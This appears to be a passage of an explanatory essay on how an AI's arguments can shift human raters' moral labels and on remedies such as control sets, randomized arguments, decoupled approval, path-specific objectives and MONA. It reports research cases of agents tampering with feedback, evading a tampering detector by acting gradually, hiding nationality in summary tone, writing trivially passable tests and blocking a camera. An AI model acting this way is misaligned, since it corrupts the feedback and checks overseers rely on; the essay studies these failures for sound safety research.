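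The study shows how a model can look helpful when the labels used to check it share their errors with the labels that trained it. A control set for moral questions therefore shouldn't include labels that the model's arguments have influenced. The study doesn't show that the classifier was useless, because 27 X-rays is a small sample and the three doctors often disagreed.

### When the control raters drift too

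Control raters may talk to the company's chatbot at home, or use one at work without saying so. Their supposedly unassisted ratings then drift as well, so comparing them with assisted ratings understates the shift.

In the earlier arithmetic example with a slant of 5 and a carry-over of 0.2, the assisted label reaches 54.4 in round ten, and the raters' own view has risen from 40 to about 50. If the control raters have had the same exposure, the company will measure a shift of about 4 points when the real one is more than 14. In later rounds, the measured gap stays at about 4 points while both groups' labels keep rising, so the influence seems to have stopped growing.

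Labels collected before raters were exposed to AI arguments avoid this problem. A company can ask each new rater to judge a fixed set of questions on the first day, before they see any arguments from its AI, and again without help three months later. To detect influence from chatbot use at home, it needs labels from before its chatbot became popular. Nobody can add to such an archive, and it becomes a less reliable baseline over time, because people may have changed their minds about honesty with the dying for reasons unrelated to AI. Recruiting people who rarely use chatbots would help separate AI's influence from those other reasons, although they may differ from other raters in age or outlook.

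Training can also spoil the comparison. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) analyses online experiments in which one recommendation system learns from both the control and treatment groups' data. What each group sees then depends partly on what the other group did, so the comparison no longer shows what would happen if everyone, or no one, received the treatment.

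The same thing can happen with labels. In the uptake-only example, the assisted label falls from 50 to 45 in the second round. If the company trains on an equal mix of the assisted 50 and the control raters' 40, the second model argues for 45 instead of 50, and the assisted label falls to 42.5. The gap between the groups is then 2.5 points instead of 5. Mixing in control labels reduces the influence, but the company can no longer tell from the gap how strong the influence would be without them. To find out, it would have to train a separate model on each group's labels.

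### Choosing arguments at random

A company can learn more by randomly assigning the argument each rater sees. This is practical with large groups. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who evaluated AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from corporate reports.

Suppose raters who read an argument for rating the lie 30 give it 37 on average, and raters who read an argument for 70 give it 49. The two positions are 40 points apart and the labels are 12 points apart, so uptake is 0.3. The company can then work backwards to the raters' own view:

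own view = (label − uptake × position) / (1 − uptake) = (37 − 0.3 × 30) / 0.7 = 40

The calculation gives the same answer for the other group, but it depends on knowing which position each argument pushes towards. If both arguments push towards positions 5 points higher than the company thinks, the company will still estimate uptake correctly at 0.3, but it will put the raters' own view at about 42. Random assignment therefore can't detect a slant that all the arguments share unless some raters see no argument.

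Random assignment also removes one way that training can reward a model for influencing raters. In the earlier example, a model that chose its own arguments came to use the one about the aunt's fear 94% of the time, which would raise approval of the condoning reply from 55% to 68%. If the company picks the argument at random, approval stays at 55%, and the company learns that the two arguments have very different effects. The drawback is that half the raters read an argument the model would not have chosen, perhaps for good reason.

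*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) presents a subtler version for search engines. A search engine may predict which results are news and feature those results. Featured results get more clicks, which the system then treats as further evidence that they are news. The paper's method adds a small random amount to every prediction and checks whether the next prediction moves with it. The random amount can affect the next prediction only through feedback.

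A company could have its model argue for positions slightly above or below its own view, at random, and check whether the next model's view moves the same way. The standard error of the estimated feedback is about

s / (σ × √n)

where s is how much the next model's views vary for other reasons, σ is the size of the random changes and n is the number of questions. With s at 15 points, σ at 5 and 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.03, which is small enough to detect an uptake of 11%. With 1,000 questions it is about 0.09, which is too large.

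Larger random changes make feedback easier to measure, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that they make the published predictions worse. For raters, larger changes mean reading arguments for positions further from the model's own view. Wager and colleagues tested the method by adding artificial feedback to past data from a real search system, and recovered the feedback's general shape. They had not yet detected naturally occurring feedback. Their method can't detect a constant push in one direction, so it misses a shared slant. Subtracting the estimated feedback also introduces errors, so a company may do better to leave weak feedback uncorrected.

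### Records of who supplied what

A company can't do any of these calculations unless it knows what each rater saw. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, cites work in which recording the predictions during data collection is a prerequisite for finding their effect. For an argument-assisted label, a useful record would include the raw rating, the full text of the argument, the version of the model that wrote it, the position it supported, the date and the final rating.

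Such records limit the damage, though they don't reduce the influence. If a company learns that one version of its model never mentioned the daughter abroad, it can find every label that followed that version's arguments and collect those labels again.

*Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) shows why the first rating should be recorded. Participants labelled social media posts, saw an AI's suggestions and could then change their labels. They changed about 16% of them, and their final labels matched the AI's about 48% of the time. Comparing the first and final labels shows that the AI's suggestions can account for at most about a third of those matches, which could not be worked out from the final labels alone.

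Storing records is cheap, but they could be misused. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this kind of data, arguments stored with the ratings given before and after them, to train a model to predict which replies persuade people. The records also can't include AI help that raters don't disclose.

### Arguments from another model

If an older, frozen model writes the arguments, training can't reward it for moving raters, and its slant can't grow. But a frozen model also can't learn from its raters. In the uptake-only example, the influence faded because each new model moved closer to the raters, from 60 to 50 to 45. A frozen model keeps arguing for 60, so the label stays at 50 in every round. If raters also carry over a fifth of each shift, their own view reaches 53 after ten rounds and eventually settles at 60. That is better than a view that keeps rising without limit, but the limit is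 whatever position the frozen model happened to hold.

The model in training may also learn to exploit a frozen one. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), one model summarised invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a second, frozen model decided from the summary whether to grant the loan. Nationality always predicted the right answer in this data. When training rewarded the first model according to the frozen model's decisions, it learned to vary the tone of its summaries by nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. Similarly, if a frozen model writes arguments about a new model's replies, the new model could learn to phrase its replies in ways that draw out stronger arguments in their favour.

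Using another company's model may avoid this if the developer never trains against it. But models from different companies often share leanings, and an older model will usually know less and argue less well.

### Keep every label, not just the majority

Majority voting enlarges a shift in labels, as it probably did in the tagging experiment. With five raters per question, a shift from 60% to 68% grows from 8 points to 13. The shift also becomes harder to detect, because 500 labels yield only 100 majority votes, and the z-score falls from 2.6 to about 2.1.

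A company can instead store every label and train its reward model to predict what share of raters will approve. This needs more raters per question, because a share estimated from five raters has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 7 for 50 raters.

Storing every label can't bring back disagreement that the AI's help has already removed. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 18 annotators divided video footage into segments. Most of them worked faster when they started from an AI's draft, with a median time saving of 35%, and their results became more alike. The study concludes that the draft helped them agree on clearer boundaries without changing the meaning. With moral labels, the same pattern could mean that minority views had disappeared, so the company would have to compare the spread of assisted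 labels with that of its control set.

### Decoupled approval

Three further proposals change how the model learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model receives feedback on the action it has just taken. If that action also distorted the feedback, training reinforces the distortion. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the two. At each step, the model draws two actions independently. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to judge the other, called the query. Training then changes the model's parameters, θ, by

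α × d × ∇ log π(k)

where k is the query, π(k) is the probability that the model chooses it, d is the approval it receives and α sets the size of the step. If the action carried out has raised all approval by the same amount, the increase is as likely to fall on one query as on another, so on average it cancels out.

During labeling, the model could write an argument and a reply, then independently write a second pair. The rater would read the argument from the first pair and judge the reply from the second. An argument that put raters in a generous mood would then not raise the rating of the reply written with it.

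Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores feedback for the agent as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can move the blocks by bumping into them. The results below are for fully trained agents.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
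| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that can't be tampered with | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from judging each action on its merits instead of adding up later rewards. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. But the approval came from a trained network that already knew how to do the task, and a company can't assume that its raters do.

The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering changes the feedback on every query equally. An argument about the aunt's fear changes it unequally, for example by adding 15 points to a comforting reply and taking 15 off a candid one. Decoupling would not remove that 30-point shift toward the comforting reply. Uesato and colleagues say their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

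They also penalised the agent whenever a detector caught it tampering. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes, often without setting off the detector. They suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system instead. A company could likewise use its control set to decide whether to deploy a model, and never train a model to make the measured shift look small.

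### Ignoring gains that come through changed people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something "delicate" if it is both easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Their method lets a model respond to delicate things but gives it no credit for results it gets by changing them.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person because that earns more points. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route.

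The same rule for a rater's moral view would be

reward = approval under the view the rater would have had by default

If the model's argument raises a rater's mark for a reply from 40 to 55, ordinary training uses 55 as the reward. A path-specific objective uses 40, the mark the rater would have given without the argument, so the model gains nothing by persuading the rater. Decoupled approval and uninfluenceable learning are both special cases of this approach.

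A company would have to estimate the 40. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments alone can't reveal such effects over several steps, so the company would need a simulation or extra assumptions. The estimate is easier when a rater reads one argument and gives one rating, because the company can use a randomly chosen control group.

In a simulated recommendation system whose users come to like whatever they see, the method slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat. Removing the reward for influence is enough only if the influence that remains is harmless. A model that happens to write better about comfort than about candour would still shift the labels.

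*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* raises a different objection. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants when he first arrives, while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If it keeps serving those wishes, it may encourage thinking he would otherwise have come to question. Asking him again later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept his views from changing. Similarly, scoring replies by a rater's first 40 discards whatever they learned from the doctors' forecast.

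A company could treat only part of the rater's mind as delicate. In the recommendation experiment, the system could still benefit when satisfied users came back more often, but not when their tastes changed. In the aunt's case, training could credit the model for changing what raters believe about her condition, but not for changing how much they value candour. Raters would then have to report the two separately, even though many arguments change both. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

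### Limits on planning ahead

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each step separately, so a later success doesn't add to the reward for an earlier step. To keep the model useful, the reward includes an overseer's judgment of how promising each step looks for the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this on a model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

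How well MONA works depends on the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied a small grid world in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original project's data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the agent still didn't cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs were very short, so the agent may have needed more training.

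For labels, the bigger problem is that an argument and the rating that follows can happen in one step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA can't stop a model from winning approval with a single flattering reply, and that it still leaves an incentive to mislead the person giving approval. MONA would help against slower influence, such as a model making raters more receptive on Monday to get better ratings on Friday.

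A short horizon can make some influence worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of clickbait, which gets clicks but later loses the user's trust. A model trained to look only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss, so it might keep using pushy arguments long after raters have begun to resent them.

### What gets lost when influence is suppressed?

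Several of these measures aim to remove the model's influence, although some of that influence helps. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the trade-off. The researchers had language models judge whether other AI systems had completed tasks such as moving a database. The judges could run code and inspect the results. The researchers then added a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work, and the note always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict.

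For one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. A single instruction not to defer to earlier reviews was the most effective remedy. It cut the harmful changes to 5%, but also cut the helpful ones to 12%. A second check of negative verdicts barely reduced either, leaving the harmful changes at 16% and the helpful ones at 29%.

The instruction improves accuracy only if the unaided judge is right more than about 58% of the time, because it prevents 13 harmful changes for every 100 correct verdicts but also 18 corrections for every 100 wrong ones. Accuracy rises by about 7 points if the judge is right 80% of the time and falls by about 6 if it is right 40% of the time.

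The exact figures won't carry over to people, and only about a third of the helpful changes came from the judge investigating better. In the rest, the judge reached the right verdict without reasoning better. Brown and colleagues conclude that a judge should credit an outside opinion only when the judge's own checks support it. A rater can check the doctors' forecast, but not the claim that the aunt's peace of mind matters more than her right to know.

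Suppressing influence is most likely to do harm on questions where first reactions are least reliable, and those are the questions for which companies want reflective labels. For moral questions, nobody can calculate whether raters are above or below the 58% line, because there is no answer key to show how often their first judgment is right.
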